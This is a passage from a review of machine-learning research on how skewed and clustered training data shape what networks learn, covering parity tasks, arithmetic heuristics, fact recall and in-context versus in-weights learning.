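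One likely reason networks trained on a power law passed uniform tests without a second phase is that the power law still produced some sequences with rare permutations, while the biased data contained essentially no inputs with 50 negative bits. The design of the learner may also matter. Cornacchia and Mossel note that Malach and colleagues showed in 2021 that gradient descent can learn parity from biased data if the network has the parity calculation built in. The learner in the power-law theorem has a similar advantage because multiplication is built into it.

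A fixed mixture can sometimes replace the two phases. In *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) combined uniform inputs with inputs in which only about one bit in 100 was negative. For a parity of five bits, training first on the mostly positive inputs saved many steps when they were a small part of the data. When they made up half of the data, training on them first slowed learning slightly. The network probably had enough of both kinds in that mixture to find the relevant bits and learn the full rule at the same time.

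Biased data help only if the common cases follow the same rule as the rest. Cornacchia and Mossel constructed functions that multiply one set of bits when few bits are positive and a completely different set when many are. Early training on inputs with few positive bits teaches the network nothing about the second set. The researchers proved that every training plan with a fixed number of phases fails to teach at least one such function.

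### Sampling numbers by size

In arithmetic, the usual way to skew the data is to make small numbers more common. Charton (2023), in *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, trained small transformers to find the largest number that divides two others, each up to a million. With uniform sampling, 90% of the numbers are above 100,000, so easy problems such as 6 and 9 almost never appear. Charton compared this with log-uniform sampling, which makes one-digit numbers as common as six-digit ones. A number's probability is then roughly inversely proportional to its size, which is close to a Zipf distribution with α = 1.

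All the tests used uniformly sampled inputs or pairs chosen so that every answer from 1 to 100 was equally common. In base 10, a network trained on uniform inputs got 13 of those 100 answers right, and one trained on log-uniform inputs got 48. The best result in any base rose from 38 to 73.

The network with 13 correct answers was right on 84.7% of random pairs, because most pairs have a small greatest common divisor. It had learned to recognize divisors such as 2, 4, 5 and 25 from the last digits, and it output the largest one it recognized in both numbers. If the correct answer was 15, it output 5, and if the correct answer was 7, it output 1. This method is a heuristic because it works on only part of the domain. Networks trained on log-uniform inputs used the same method but recognized more divisors, including all the primes up to 11 in base 10. None of them learned Euclid's algorithm,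 the standard procedure, which works for any two numbers.

Skewing the inputs helped, but so did making the answers less skewed. When the inputs are uniform, the answer $k$ has a probability proportional to $1/k^2$, so large answers are very rare. Using log-uniform inputs and also making this probability proportional to $1/k$ raised the best result to 91.

In base 10, the network's predictions became unstable when every answer was equally common in training. It still grouped pairs by the divisors it knew, but no answer within a group was more common than the others, so its choice kept changing. For one large group of pairs, it answered 1, then 19 for about half of them an epoch later, and 73 for all of them an epoch after that. Its accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% to 6% in a single epoch. With a skewed distribution, the most common answer in each group is also the smallest, and the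 network learns to give that answer. Uniform answers weren't always worse, however. In base 1000, a network trained on them eventually got 95 of the 100 answers right, although it was right only 43% of the time when the answer was 1.

In *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025) found an even larger effect of input frequencies. Their networks calculated the remainder when $a^b$ is divided by $c$, with $a$ and $b$ up to a million and $c$ up to 100. The table gives accuracy on a test with uniform inputs and uniform answers.

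| Training inputs $a$ and $b$ | Answers left as they come | Answers made uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 13% | 28% |
| Log-uniform | 80% | 79% |

Africa and colleagues think log-uniform inputs help by correcting an imbalance in the answers. But correcting that imbalance directly raised accuracy only to 28%, so the inputs must also help in some other way, perhaps by supplying easy problems. By the paper's formula, about 3% of the exponents are 1, and the task is then just to divide $a$ by $c$ and give the remainder.

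These experiments are less direct evidence that unequal frequencies help than the ones with random rankings, because the common numbers were also the easy ones, and both skew and easiness may have contributed. Teaching small numbers first might give some of the same benefit, but Charton points out that a fixed distribution avoids the risk that the network forgets early examples when the data change.

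### Learning to recall facts

Skew can also help a network learn facts that don't follow from one another. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained transformers on short biographies of invented people, each with six facts such as a birthplace and an employer. They tested the networks on new sentences about the same people, so memorizing particular sentences was not enough.

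The networks quickly learned which birthplaces and employers were common overall, then stopped improving for a long time before they began to learn about individuals. The length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people. Meanwhile, the networks were developing attention patterns that pass information from a person's name to the place where the fact is needed. When the researchers gave a new network the attention patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared.

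A network can't infer one person's birthplace from another's, so it has to store each one separately. But examples of people who appear often in the training data can help it build the recall circuit, which it then uses for everyone, somewhat like a rule for looking up facts.

Skewed data shortened the plateau, which was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8. Suppose a network is trained on 64,000 biographies drawn from a population of 64,000 people. Under uniform sampling, each person appears about once on average, so the network gets little evidence that a person's birthplace stays the same across biographies. With α = 0.7, the most common person appears about 716 times and the thousandth most common about six times, while the rarest has about a 30% chance of appearing at all. The network can build the circuit from the people who appear often, but it then takes longer to learn about the rare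 ones. When α was too high, the plateau grew longer again, probably because the networks overfitted to a few people.

The best fixed distribution therefore depends on how much training is left after the plateau. More skew was better when there were more people or fewer training steps, because the plateau then took up a larger share of training. Most of these comparisons used a single run per setting, so the exact values are less reliable than the general pattern.

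This range of exponents is lower than the one that worked for permutations, where networks failed at α = 0.75. That may be because a fact doesn't have to be combined with others. In the hidden-signs task, the training signal for each skill depends on how much progress the learner has made on the other $k-1$.

Zucchet and colleagues got better results by changing the distribution during training. They first trained the network on biographies of a small group of people, then sampled everyone equally often. The small group shortened the plateau, and uniform sampling then gave the network as much practice as possible with each person. Networks trained this way learned more facts than those trained with the best fixed power law the researchers tried, especially when there were many people. Every biography was equally difficult, so this curriculum, unlike most, did not start with easier examples.

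The early group has to stay in the data after the switch. When the researchers then trained a network only on new people, it lost much of the information it had stored about the early group within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new people. Its attention patterns hardly changed, so it seems to have kept the general ability to recall facts while overwriting the facts themselves.

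## How skew and clustering divide learning between weights and context

A network doesn't need to store a rare fact if the fact is in its input. A transformer can answer from what training has stored in its weights (in-weights learning) or from examples earlier in the input (in-context learning). Training data with clustered repetitions and a long tail of rare items tends to favor in-context learning, while steady repetition of the same items favors in-weights learning.

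### One sequence, two routes

Suppose a network reads handwritten characters, each followed by a numeric label. One input contains three drawings of one character, each followed by 412, three drawings of another, each followed by 87, and two more characters with their labels. It ends with a new drawing of the first character, and the network has to supply the label. If that character has had the label 412 throughout training, the network can recall it. It can also look for similar drawings in the input and copy the number that follows them. Both methods give 412, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the network used.

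Chan and colleagues trained transformers on inputs like this, using Omniglot, which has 20 drawings of each of 1,623 characters. In their "bursty" inputs, the final character had already appeared three times. A second character also appeared three times, so the network couldn't succeed by copying the most common label. In the other inputs, all the characters were random, and the network usually had to rely on its weights.

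To test in-context learning, the researchers used two characters that were not in the training data and labelled them 0 and 1 at random in each input, so the model could not get the labels from its weights. To test in-weights learning, they had the model predict the usual label of a character from the training data that did not appear earlier in the input.

A larger share of bursty inputs improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. With that share fixed at 90%, increasing the number of character classes from 100 to 1,600 had the same two effects, and both grew stronger with 12,800 classes, which the researchers created by rotating and flipping the images. Having more classes meant showing each one less often, but this doesn't fully explain the weaker in-weights learning, because a network with 1,600 classes still knew far fewer labels after the same number of showings per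 class. In-context learning required both burstiness and a large number of classes.

Networks also relied more on context when labels were harder to store in their weights. This happened when each character had several possible labels, with the label changing between inputs but staying the same within each one. It also happened when networks saw 20 different drawings of each character instead of the same drawing every time. The second result surprised the researchers, because varied drawings also make it harder to match the final character to earlier examples. Apparently, the variation interfered with storage more than with matching.

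The type of network mattered too. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads an input one step at a time, never learned to use the context, even with the same training data and about the same number of weights.

### Why a skew near 1 preserved both routes

In these experiments all the classes were equally common, and no network was good at both kinds of learning. Chan and colleagues then gave the 12,800 classes Zipfian frequencies. The table shows how much of the data would come from each end of the ranking.

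| Zipf exponent | Ten most common classes | Classes ranked below 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 0.08% | 92% |
| α = 1 | 29% | 25% |
| α = 2 | 94% | 0.06% |

With α = 0, the networks learned only from context. As α rose, they got better at recalling the ten most common classes and worse at in-context learning. At α = 1 they did both well. The shares in the table suggest that the common classes appeared often enough to be worth storing, while the tail was still large enough to make reading the context useful. But at α = 3, where three classes made up 97% of the data, the networks no longer reliably recalled all of the top ten.

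Word frequencies in many languages have a Zipf exponent close to 1, which is also near the best value in Chan and colleagues' experiments. They call this a coincidence and expect the best value to change with the training setup.

The networks did no better than chance on rare classes at any exponent, but "rare" meant every class outside the top ten. If the test sampled those 12,790 classes evenly, a network that had learned the 50 most common of them would have scored only about 0.4%. So the networks didn't store the tail, though they may have stored some classes in the middle.

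Feldman's argument that learners should store rare cases assumes they must answer from memory. A bursty input already includes the rare class's label, so the network gains very little by storing it.

### How the routes compete and share parts

Reading a label from context takes at least two steps. One part of the network attaches information about each drawing to the label that follows it, and a later part finds the label whose drawing matches the final one. Researchers call this circuit an **induction head**, although strictly the term refers only to the later part. Neither part is much use without the other, so the training signal for learning either one is weak at first.

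Memorized answers can weaken that learning signal further. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, analysed a simplified transformer that reads pairs of tokens and has to complete the last pair. Common tokens usually have a fixed partner, which the network can memorize. Let $f_r$ be the share of rare tokens and $f_v$ the share of cases in which a common token has an unusual partner. Once the network has memorized the usual partners, the average gradient on the context circuit shrinks by a factor of about

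$$f_r + (1-f_r)\,f_v$$

If 10% of tokens are rare and 5% of common ones have an unusual partner, the factor is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, so the context circuit gets about a seventh of the signal it would otherwise get. With no rare tokens and no unusual partners, it would get almost none. Repeating the relevant pair $b$ times in an input multiplies the signal by about $b$, provided the repeated pairs fill only a small part of the input. The formula therefore accounts for the effects of rare classes and changing labels in the Omniglot experiments, and the multiplication by $b$ accounts for the effect of burstiness.

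In Musat and colleagues' model, the network memorizes first and learns to use context later. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found the reverse order in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They trained two-layer transformers on 12,800 Omniglot classes, using only bursty inputs. The networks soon learned to read labels from context but lost this ability with further training. The order probably differed because these labels were harder to memorize. Musat and colleagues' network can store all the usual partners by strengthening a single component of its weights, while memorizing the labels for 12,800 classes of varied drawings takes much longer.

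The networks ended up with a hybrid strategy rather than pure recall. They used their weights to decide which label belonged to a character, but could choose only among the labels in the input. Singh and colleagues showed the role of the weights by swapping labels. Suppose two characters have had the labels 24 and 25 throughout training, and an input reverses them. For the first character, a network that relies on the context outputs 25, and one that uses the hybrid strategy outputs 24. The networks shifted from the first answer to the second as training continued. When the correct label was missing from the input, they did barely better than chance. So a network that loses in-context learning doesn't necessarily gain the ability to recall labels that aren't in the input.

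The two strategies also helped each other, because both used the same second-layer heads to copy a label from the input. When Singh and colleagues reassigned the labels in every input, so that only in-context learning could work, new networks learned very slowly. They learned quickly if they started with the second layer of a network that had already learned the hybrid strategy. But a network did not develop in-context learning from bursty inputs if it had first fully learned the hybrid strategy from data where only that strategy worked.

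### Exact copies and harder labels

Clustering does not always produce in-context learning. *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) reports that bursty inputs produced it on Omniglot but not on CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 or a set of textures, which all contain more complex images. Networks learned from context on all three when the input contained exact copies of the final image instead of other images of the same class. On Omniglot, a single copy was enough.

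Exact copies probably help because they make the matching step very easy, so the network can learn the other step first. They can also make in-context learning last. When Singh and colleagues made the matching drawing in the input identical to the final one, their networks kept using the context instead of switching to the hybrid strategy.

This is consistent with the finding that varied drawings favour context. In the experiments with exact copies, only the images within one input were identical. Each class still had many different images across the training data, which made its label hard to store. The best data for in-context learning may therefore be varied across inputs and repetitive within them.

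Bratulić and colleagues also made labels harder to store by giving the final image's class a random wrong label in 20% of inputs. If the class had appeared earlier in the input, its label changed there too, so the context was still reliable. Networks trained on only 200 Omniglot classes learned from context with this change but not without it.

The examples in an input also have to differ from one another. *Contrast Matters* (2026) reports that contrast within a context separates in-context learning from indiscriminate copying of labels. If every label in an input were the same, for instance, a network could copy any of them without comparing the examples. The second repeated character in the Omniglot inputs guarded against a similar shortcut.

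### Repetition in text

In ordinary text, the equivalent of a character and its label might be a pair of words such as "Marie Curie". If the name has already appeared, a model can use it to predict "Curie" after the next "Marie". *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) separates two properties of such repetition. Frequency is how often a word from earlier in the input reappears, and reliability is how often the same word follows it again.

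Researchers trained small language models on artificial text based on the word-pair statistics of real web pages. The models formed induction heads when repetition had a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, but not when the two values were reversed. In both cases, 3% of the tokens completed a repeated pair, so models seem to learn copying better from repetition that is less frequent but more reliable.

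The shape of the word distribution had less effect. In Aoyama and colleagues' fully synthetic text, induction heads formed with uniform, bell-shaped and Zipfian word frequencies when repetition was very frequent and reliable, as long as each word affected which word came next. Zipfian frequencies made a difference only in borderline cases. When repetition had a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only in Zipfian text whose words also fell into categories. Skew may therefore matter less for learning to use context than for keeping that ability once the network has begun to store answers in its weights.

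In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this in an experiment with 50,000 invented people. Each person had four facts, such as a university and a city of birth. When each training document stated a person's facts only once, the network learned to recall them but couldn't use facts supplied in the input. When documents stated the facts twice in different words, the network learned to do both, but it followed the input even when that contradicted something it had learned well.

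The researchers then made 1% of the facts wrong in the first of the two descriptions, so copying from it could be at most 99% accurate, while recall could still be perfect. As training went on, the network came to rely more on recall than on the input. It also became worse at reading facts from the input about people it had not seen in training. Zipfian frequencies (α = 1) prevented much of this loss. The table shows accuracy on questions about unseen people whose facts were in the input.

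| Wrong facts in the first description | Uniform frequencies | Zipfian frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

With the skewed data, the network learned to use whichever was more reliable, its memory or the input. When the two conflicted, it came to rely more on memory for the most common 5% of people but continued to rely more on the input for the rarest 5%. For rare people, it sometimes followed the input even when it could recall the correct fact. This pattern depended on errors in the training documents as well as skew. Without errors, the network relied too much on the input for everyone. Kim and colleagues report similar dynamics in language models trained on real text.

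The length of the training inputs also affects what a model stores. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, trained models with 20 million to 750 million weights on the same 10 billion tokens of books, cut into pieces of 512 to 32,768 tokens. Accuracy on general language and knowledge questions peaked with pieces of about 2,048 tokens and then fell. The researchers think a model gains less from storing information in its weights when it has more useful text in its context. But they also found evidence that the best training length depends partly on the length of the test items. The test questions were short, so a mismatch in length may explain some of the decline.

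A second experiment avoids most of this problem. Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned models with up to 14 billion weights on questions about subjects such as law and health. Every training question came with eight documents, of which none, four or eight were about the right subject. Models that trained with more relevant documents did better when the test supplied documents supporting the correct answer, but worse when it supplied no documents or ones supporting a wrong answer. Because the number of documents in training never changed, their relevance must have had its own effect.

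### In-context learning is not rule learning

A network that takes its answer from context may apply a rule to the examples there or copy the answer from the most similar one. The tests with new Omniglot characters can't distinguish between these, because a network can pass them just by matching drawings.

In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (2022), Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues used the partial-exposure test, in which a rule and similarity to examples give different answers for a combination of features missing from the examples. Each item was a list of 64 numbers, with one feature in each half. When the examples were in the training data, small transformers consistently followed the rule, ignoring the irrelevant feature. When the examples were in the input, the transformers were equally likely to give the label of either similar example,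 as an exemplar learner would. They had learned to use context on tasks that either a rule or similarity could solve, so these tasks gave them no reason to prefer similarity.

The first result seems to conflict with Dasgupta and colleagues' earlier finding that standard networks lean towards exemplars, since those networks also had to answer from their weights, but the two studies used different architectures and items. The earlier study relied mainly on image networks and photographs, in which the irrelevant feature may be easier to detect or hard to separate from the relevant one. In the later study, the two features were in separate halves of the list and equally easy to use. The items can't easily explain the whole difference in results, because simpler networks in the earlier study showed some exemplar bias even on points in a plane, a task that the later study extended to lists of 64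 numbers. No experiment has changed the architecture and the items one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

Large language models learned differently from context. Chan and colleagues described objects by colour and shape, gave them nonsense names and put these examples in the input of a model with 70 billion weights. When the examples showed that only one of the two features mattered, the model relied on that feature more than it did when both predicted the name equally well. It therefore relied partly on rules. A model with 7 billion weights relied on rules less, and one with 1 billion behaved almost exactly like an exemplar learner.

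The researchers suggest that language contains many rule-like patterns, which only larger models pick up. In support of this, a small transformer learned to apply rules to examples in its input after it was trained on inputs that required doing so. Small transformers did not learn this when they were made larger but trained on the same data as before. However, the comparison of language models covered only three sizes, so it shows a trend but doesn't establish its cause.

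One model can also use both methods on the same task. In the number game, people or models see a few numbers from an unknown set and judge which other numbers belong to it. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1-mini found a rule when it saw two numbers that were far apart, but favored nearby numbers when it saw only one. People considered both nearby numbers and rules such as "multiples of 5" even after seeing only one number.

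Large pretrained language models sometimes generalize better from information in their input than from the same information learned in their weights through fine-tuning. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. Fine-tuned models can fail at simple reversals, such as inferring that Ben is Ana's son after learning that Ana is Ben's mother. Fine-tuned models generalized better when the researchers had models draw inferences in context and added those inferences to the fine-tuning data.

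## When heuristics fit the data well enough

Sometimes two general procedures fit the training data equally well, although only one works on every case. A learner that acquires the other has done more than store examples, but it will get whole classes of new cases wrong.

### Two ways to form a question

To turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into a question, a learner could move either the first auxiliary verb (a helper such as *does*) or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both give "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" The two procedures give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Moving the main clause's auxiliary is correct, and linguists call this procedure hierarchical because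 it depends on how clauses nest. Moving the first auxiliary is a heuristic because it works only for some sentences.

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers on questions that both procedures get right. They repeated each experiment with 50 random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the examples. Every network got the familiar kinds of question right, but how it handled unambiguous questions depended on a second training task, copying statements.

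Most networks learned the hierarchical rule when every copied statement had a clause in the middle, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a structure linguists call centre embedding. When no copied statement had one, all 50 networks failed to learn the rule. The copied statements never showed how to form a question, so they must have affected which procedure the networks tended to learn.

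Qin and colleagues' explanation is that centre embedding makes word order a poor guide to grammar. In simpler sentences, a verb usually comes right after its subject, so a network can predict the verb from the previous word or two. Centre embedding puts a clause of any length between them, so the network has to keep track of which subject goes with which verb.

The same thing happened when networks changed verbs from past to present tense. "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled" should become "smiles", but a network that matches the verb to the nearest noun writes "smile". When only 5% of the training sentences had centre embedding, most networks did worse than chance on sentences like this one, where the subject and the nearest noun differ in number. As the share rose to 50%, most networks learned to match the verb to its subject.

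### Few sentence structures, many, and mixtures

Some networks never settled on either procedure. Their accuracy on unambiguous questions kept swinging, while accuracy on familiar questions stayed perfect. The networks that did settle all ended at 0% or 100% on the unambiguous questions. Mixing simple and centre-embedded statements made the swings more common, and with some mixtures the stable networks split between the two procedures. An average over seeds would hide this split, because an average of 50% could mean that half the networks had learned the rule and half the heuristic.

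Qin and colleagues also varied the number of distinct syntax trees, which are sentence structures without the words. They kept the number of copied statements at 50,000, so this is a count of types. Training was stable with fewer than 5 centre-embedded structures, but the networks learned no general procedure. It was unstable with 5 to 20, and with 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule.

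The networks trained on very few structures behaved somewhat like exemplar learners. After copying statements with only one structure, they applied the hierarchical rule to questions with the same or a similar structure. On very different structures, their accuracy was about 25%, which is what guessing would give.

More variety did not always favour the correct rule. When 99% of the copied statements were simple, adding more structures to the other 1% made networks settle on the heuristic. When the researchers removed that 1%, the networks followed neither the rule nor the heuristic.

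### Following 226 − 68 through a language model

These tests show which procedure a network's answers agree with, but not how the network produces them. Nikankin and colleagues examined the internal workings of four language models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) as they answered problems such as "226 − 68 =". The models process each of these numbers as a single unit rather than as separate digits.

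To find the arithmetic circuit, the researchers ran a model on 226 − 68 and replaced the output of one component with its output for another problem, such as 21 + 17. The more this changed the answer, the more important the component was. In Llama3-8B, the first layer adds information about each number, and one of its neurons responds to numbers that end in 8, like 68. A few attention heads then copy information about both numbers and the minus sign to the position of the "=". From about halfway through the model's 32 layers, neurons at that position raise the scores of possible answers.

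One of these neurons supports answers between 150 and 180. Others respond to a digit of the answer or to the answer's remainder after division by a small number. The table shows a simplified example in which three such heuristics each add one point.

| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Has 5 in the tens place | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 156 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
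| **158** | 1 | 1 | 1 | **3** |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

None of the three heuristics picks out 158 alone, but together they give it the highest score.

The circuit in Llama3-8B accounted for 96% of the model's performance on problems the model got right (a faithfulness of 0.96). In each of the later layers, it needed only about 200 neurons, or roughly 1.5%. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to at least one heuristic, though their standard was fairly loose. A neuron counted as a match if the heuristic covered about 60% of the problems that activated it most.

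Switching neurons off gives stronger evidence. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems it covers fell from about 95% by an average of 29 points, more than on other problems. It didn't fall to zero, partly because other heuristics still supported the right answer.

A lookup table would have a separate entry for 226 − 68, whereas each of these neurons helps with many problems. The neurons also contribute to the answer independently, unlike the school method, which works through the columns in order and borrows where necessary. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that read numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

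The method fails when the heuristics don't support the right answer strongly enough. For example, a neuron that responds to most problems whose first number is even might not respond when that number is 226. In a comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support.

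In Pythia-6.9B, the heuristics built up gradually during training. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage the researchers tested, so the heuristics don't seem to have replaced an earlier method. The tests started at step 23,000, the first saved version with good arithmetic, so they would have missed any method that disappeared before then.

### Adding with angles

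Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a different account of GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They found that these models represent a number $a$ roughly as

$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^\top$$

where the periods $T_1$ to $T_4$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and $C$ is a matrix fitted to the model. The first term grows steadily with the number. Each pair of cosine and sine terms places the number on a circle, like an hour on a clock face, so a model could add two numbers by adding their angles. The table shows this for 27 + 15.

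| Period | Angle of 27 | Angle of 15 | Angle of the sum | What it shows about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | It is even |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | Its remainder after division by 5 is 2 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | It ends in 2 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 54° | 151.2° | It ends in 42 |

The circle with period 100 would give the last two digits if the model could read it precisely, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart. On the circle with period 10 they are 36° apart, which makes the last digit much easier to read. The steadily growing term distinguishes 42 from 142.

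To test whether GPT-J uses this representation, the researchers gave it a problem with a different first number, then replaced its internal state for that number with the fitted helix for the original one. This raised the score of the original answer by up to 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they used the model's actual internal state for the original number. So the helix contains most of what the model uses to add.

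The evidence for how the model combines the two helices is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that it uses identities such as $\cos(a+b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b$, but they could not isolate this step. They acknowledge that models may also use methods other than adding angles, particularly Llama3.1-8B, where the helix for the sum had less effect.

A training experiment supports only part of their account. *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026) reports that models learned addition faster when training pushed their representations of the input numbers towards a suitable geometry. But pushing the model to represent the sum as a helix at the position that predicts the answer lowered average accuracy over training from 63.9% to 31.9%. A trained model might still form that helix on its own, but imposing it isn't a good way to teach addition.

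### Can many heuristics make an algorithm?

The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds when the answer leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 is active for every fifth answer, much like a wave with a period of 5. Nikankin and colleagues would call this a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would treat it as part of a calculation with angles. Neither description is complete. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with fitted waves, the neurons retained about 75% of the performance they gave with their actual inputs.

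Enough heuristics could together give the right answer every time within a limited range, as size estimates and parity can for sums of two digits. For numbers up to 300, they would meet the definition of a rule if the procedure were reasonably compact. They still wouldn't be a rule for addition in general, because longer numbers would need new neurons for new ranges.

Llama3-8B comes close to this within the range, with 97% accuracy on addition. GPT-J gets only 23% of the same sums right, so its heuristics are far from complete. But accuracy alone can't show whether a model uses heuristics or an algorithm, because a model that implements an algorithm imprecisely will also make mistakes. Removing a block of neighbouring sums from training might not show this either, since heuristics for size and last digits could cover the missing sums too.

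### Learning the first digit first

A network might also learn the parts of a rule in an order that makes little sense for the rule. The school method for addition starts with the units column because it determines what to carry. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add four numbers of up to three digits. The networks learned the thousands digit of the answer first and the units digit last, even when they had to write the answer backwards, starting with the units.

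The researchers attribute this to how well a single digit predicts the answer. All the numbers from 0 to 999 were equally common in training, unlike in experiments that made small numbers more common. The network therefore can't use the units digit of one number to predict the units digit of the sum, because the other three numbers make every result equally likely. But a large hundreds digit makes a large thousands digit in the answer more likely, so the network can start by learning that relationship.

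The thousands digit then helps with the hundreds digit. If the answer is below 1,000 and one of the four numbers has a hundreds digit of 7, the hundreds digit of the answer must be 7, 8 or 9. The network can continue similarly down to the units. At first it only estimates the size of the answer, which is a heuristic, but the estimate helps it learn the rest.

To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one. The networks then learned little or nothing about the lower digits, even after hundreds of thousands of steps. Because the random digits might have disrupted training, the researchers also tried correct answers with no training signal for the thousands digit. The error rates for the other three digits stayed near 90%, the level of guessing. In both experiments the network wrote the thousands digit last, so it couldn't have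 used that digit to work out the others.

Learning several parts at once can also make them interfere with each other. Networks that learned to sort four numbers sometimes combined digits from different numbers. Given 6589 and 6682, for example, a network might write 6582 and 6689. These errors occurred in 6.6% of cases when the hundreds digits and units digits were in opposite orders, as they are here, and in 3.6% when they were in the same order.

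Larger networks and a pretrained model with 1 billion weights also learned the higher digits of sums first. Having the networks write out intermediate steps changed the order, but not to the one taught in school. Zhao and colleagues didn't examine the trained networks' circuits, so it's unclear whether the networks learned a single procedure or a collection of partial ones.

A model can write out the steps of an addition without reliably following the school method. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested three versions of a model on addition with written steps. The models got 97–100% of sums right when a carry ran through every column, but only 66–74% when the digits only looked as if they would cause a long series of carries. If accuracy depended only on the number of carries, the second kind of sum should have been easier.

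### Common numbers and likely answers

A model that relies on heuristics may have better ones for numbers it has seen more often. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, found that GPT-J was more accurate at arithmetic when the numbers were common in its pretraining data. After the model saw two solved examples, its accuracy on multiplication was 78 percentage points higher when the first number was in the most common tenth than when it was in the least common tenth. For addition, the difference was 17 points.

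Frequency may not explain all of this, because small and round numbers are easy to multiply as well as common. The difference nearly disappeared when the model converted decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. The model had probably learned a rule for that task, or something close to one.

The likelihood of the answer also affects accuracy. McCoy and colleagues showed in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that language models decoding simple ciphers sometimes replaced the correct message with a more likely one, such as a well-known saying. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), they found that o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, decoded 92% of messages correctly when the answers were very likely text, but only 47% when they were very unlikely.

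Task frequency affected o1 less than it affected earlier models. It formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, although using second letters is much rarer. But it used far more reasoning tokens on the rare version, so that version was still harder for it despite the equal accuracy.

Rare inputs can also cause errors when a model writes out its reasoning. In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a model with 13 billion weights familiar problems and unusual versions of them. On school math problems, its accuracy fell from 82% on the familiar versions to 26% on the unusual ones, which used longer numbers, decimals or binary and so were harder as well as rarer. But on a task about capitalizing book titles, the model did better on the unusual version (53% versus 27%).

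Reasoning models can still benefit from having seen a problem before, even when they can solve many new ones. *VeRA* (2026) tested 16 models on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and on versions that required the same calculation with new inputs. On versions written by Claude Opus 4.6, average accuracy fell by 15.1 points for the 2024 competition and 6.3 points for 2025. Versions written by two other models showed the same pattern. Any difficulty added by the new inputs wouldn't easily explain why the drop was about twice as large for problems that had been in circulation a year longer.

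### When frequency itself suggests the answer

These comparisons can't show that frequency causes the differences, because common and rare cases differ in other ways. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) varied the frequencies directly. They trained small language models to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Larger countries tend to appear more often in text, so choosing the more common name is a useful heuristic, although it gives the wrong answer for France and Brazil.

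When worked comparisons made up 0.1% of the training data, the models first chose the more common name, then favoured whichever name came first or last in the question, and finally learned to choose the larger country. At 0.01%, they never reached the last stage, and at 1%, they skipped the second.

Making the countries equally common greatly weakened the first stage, and the models learned the correct comparison sooner. In other experiments, unequal frequencies helped networks learn composed rules, but in the main versions of those experiments, researchers assigned frequencies at random, so frequency gave no clue to the answer. Here the unequal frequencies created a heuristic that competed with the correct method.

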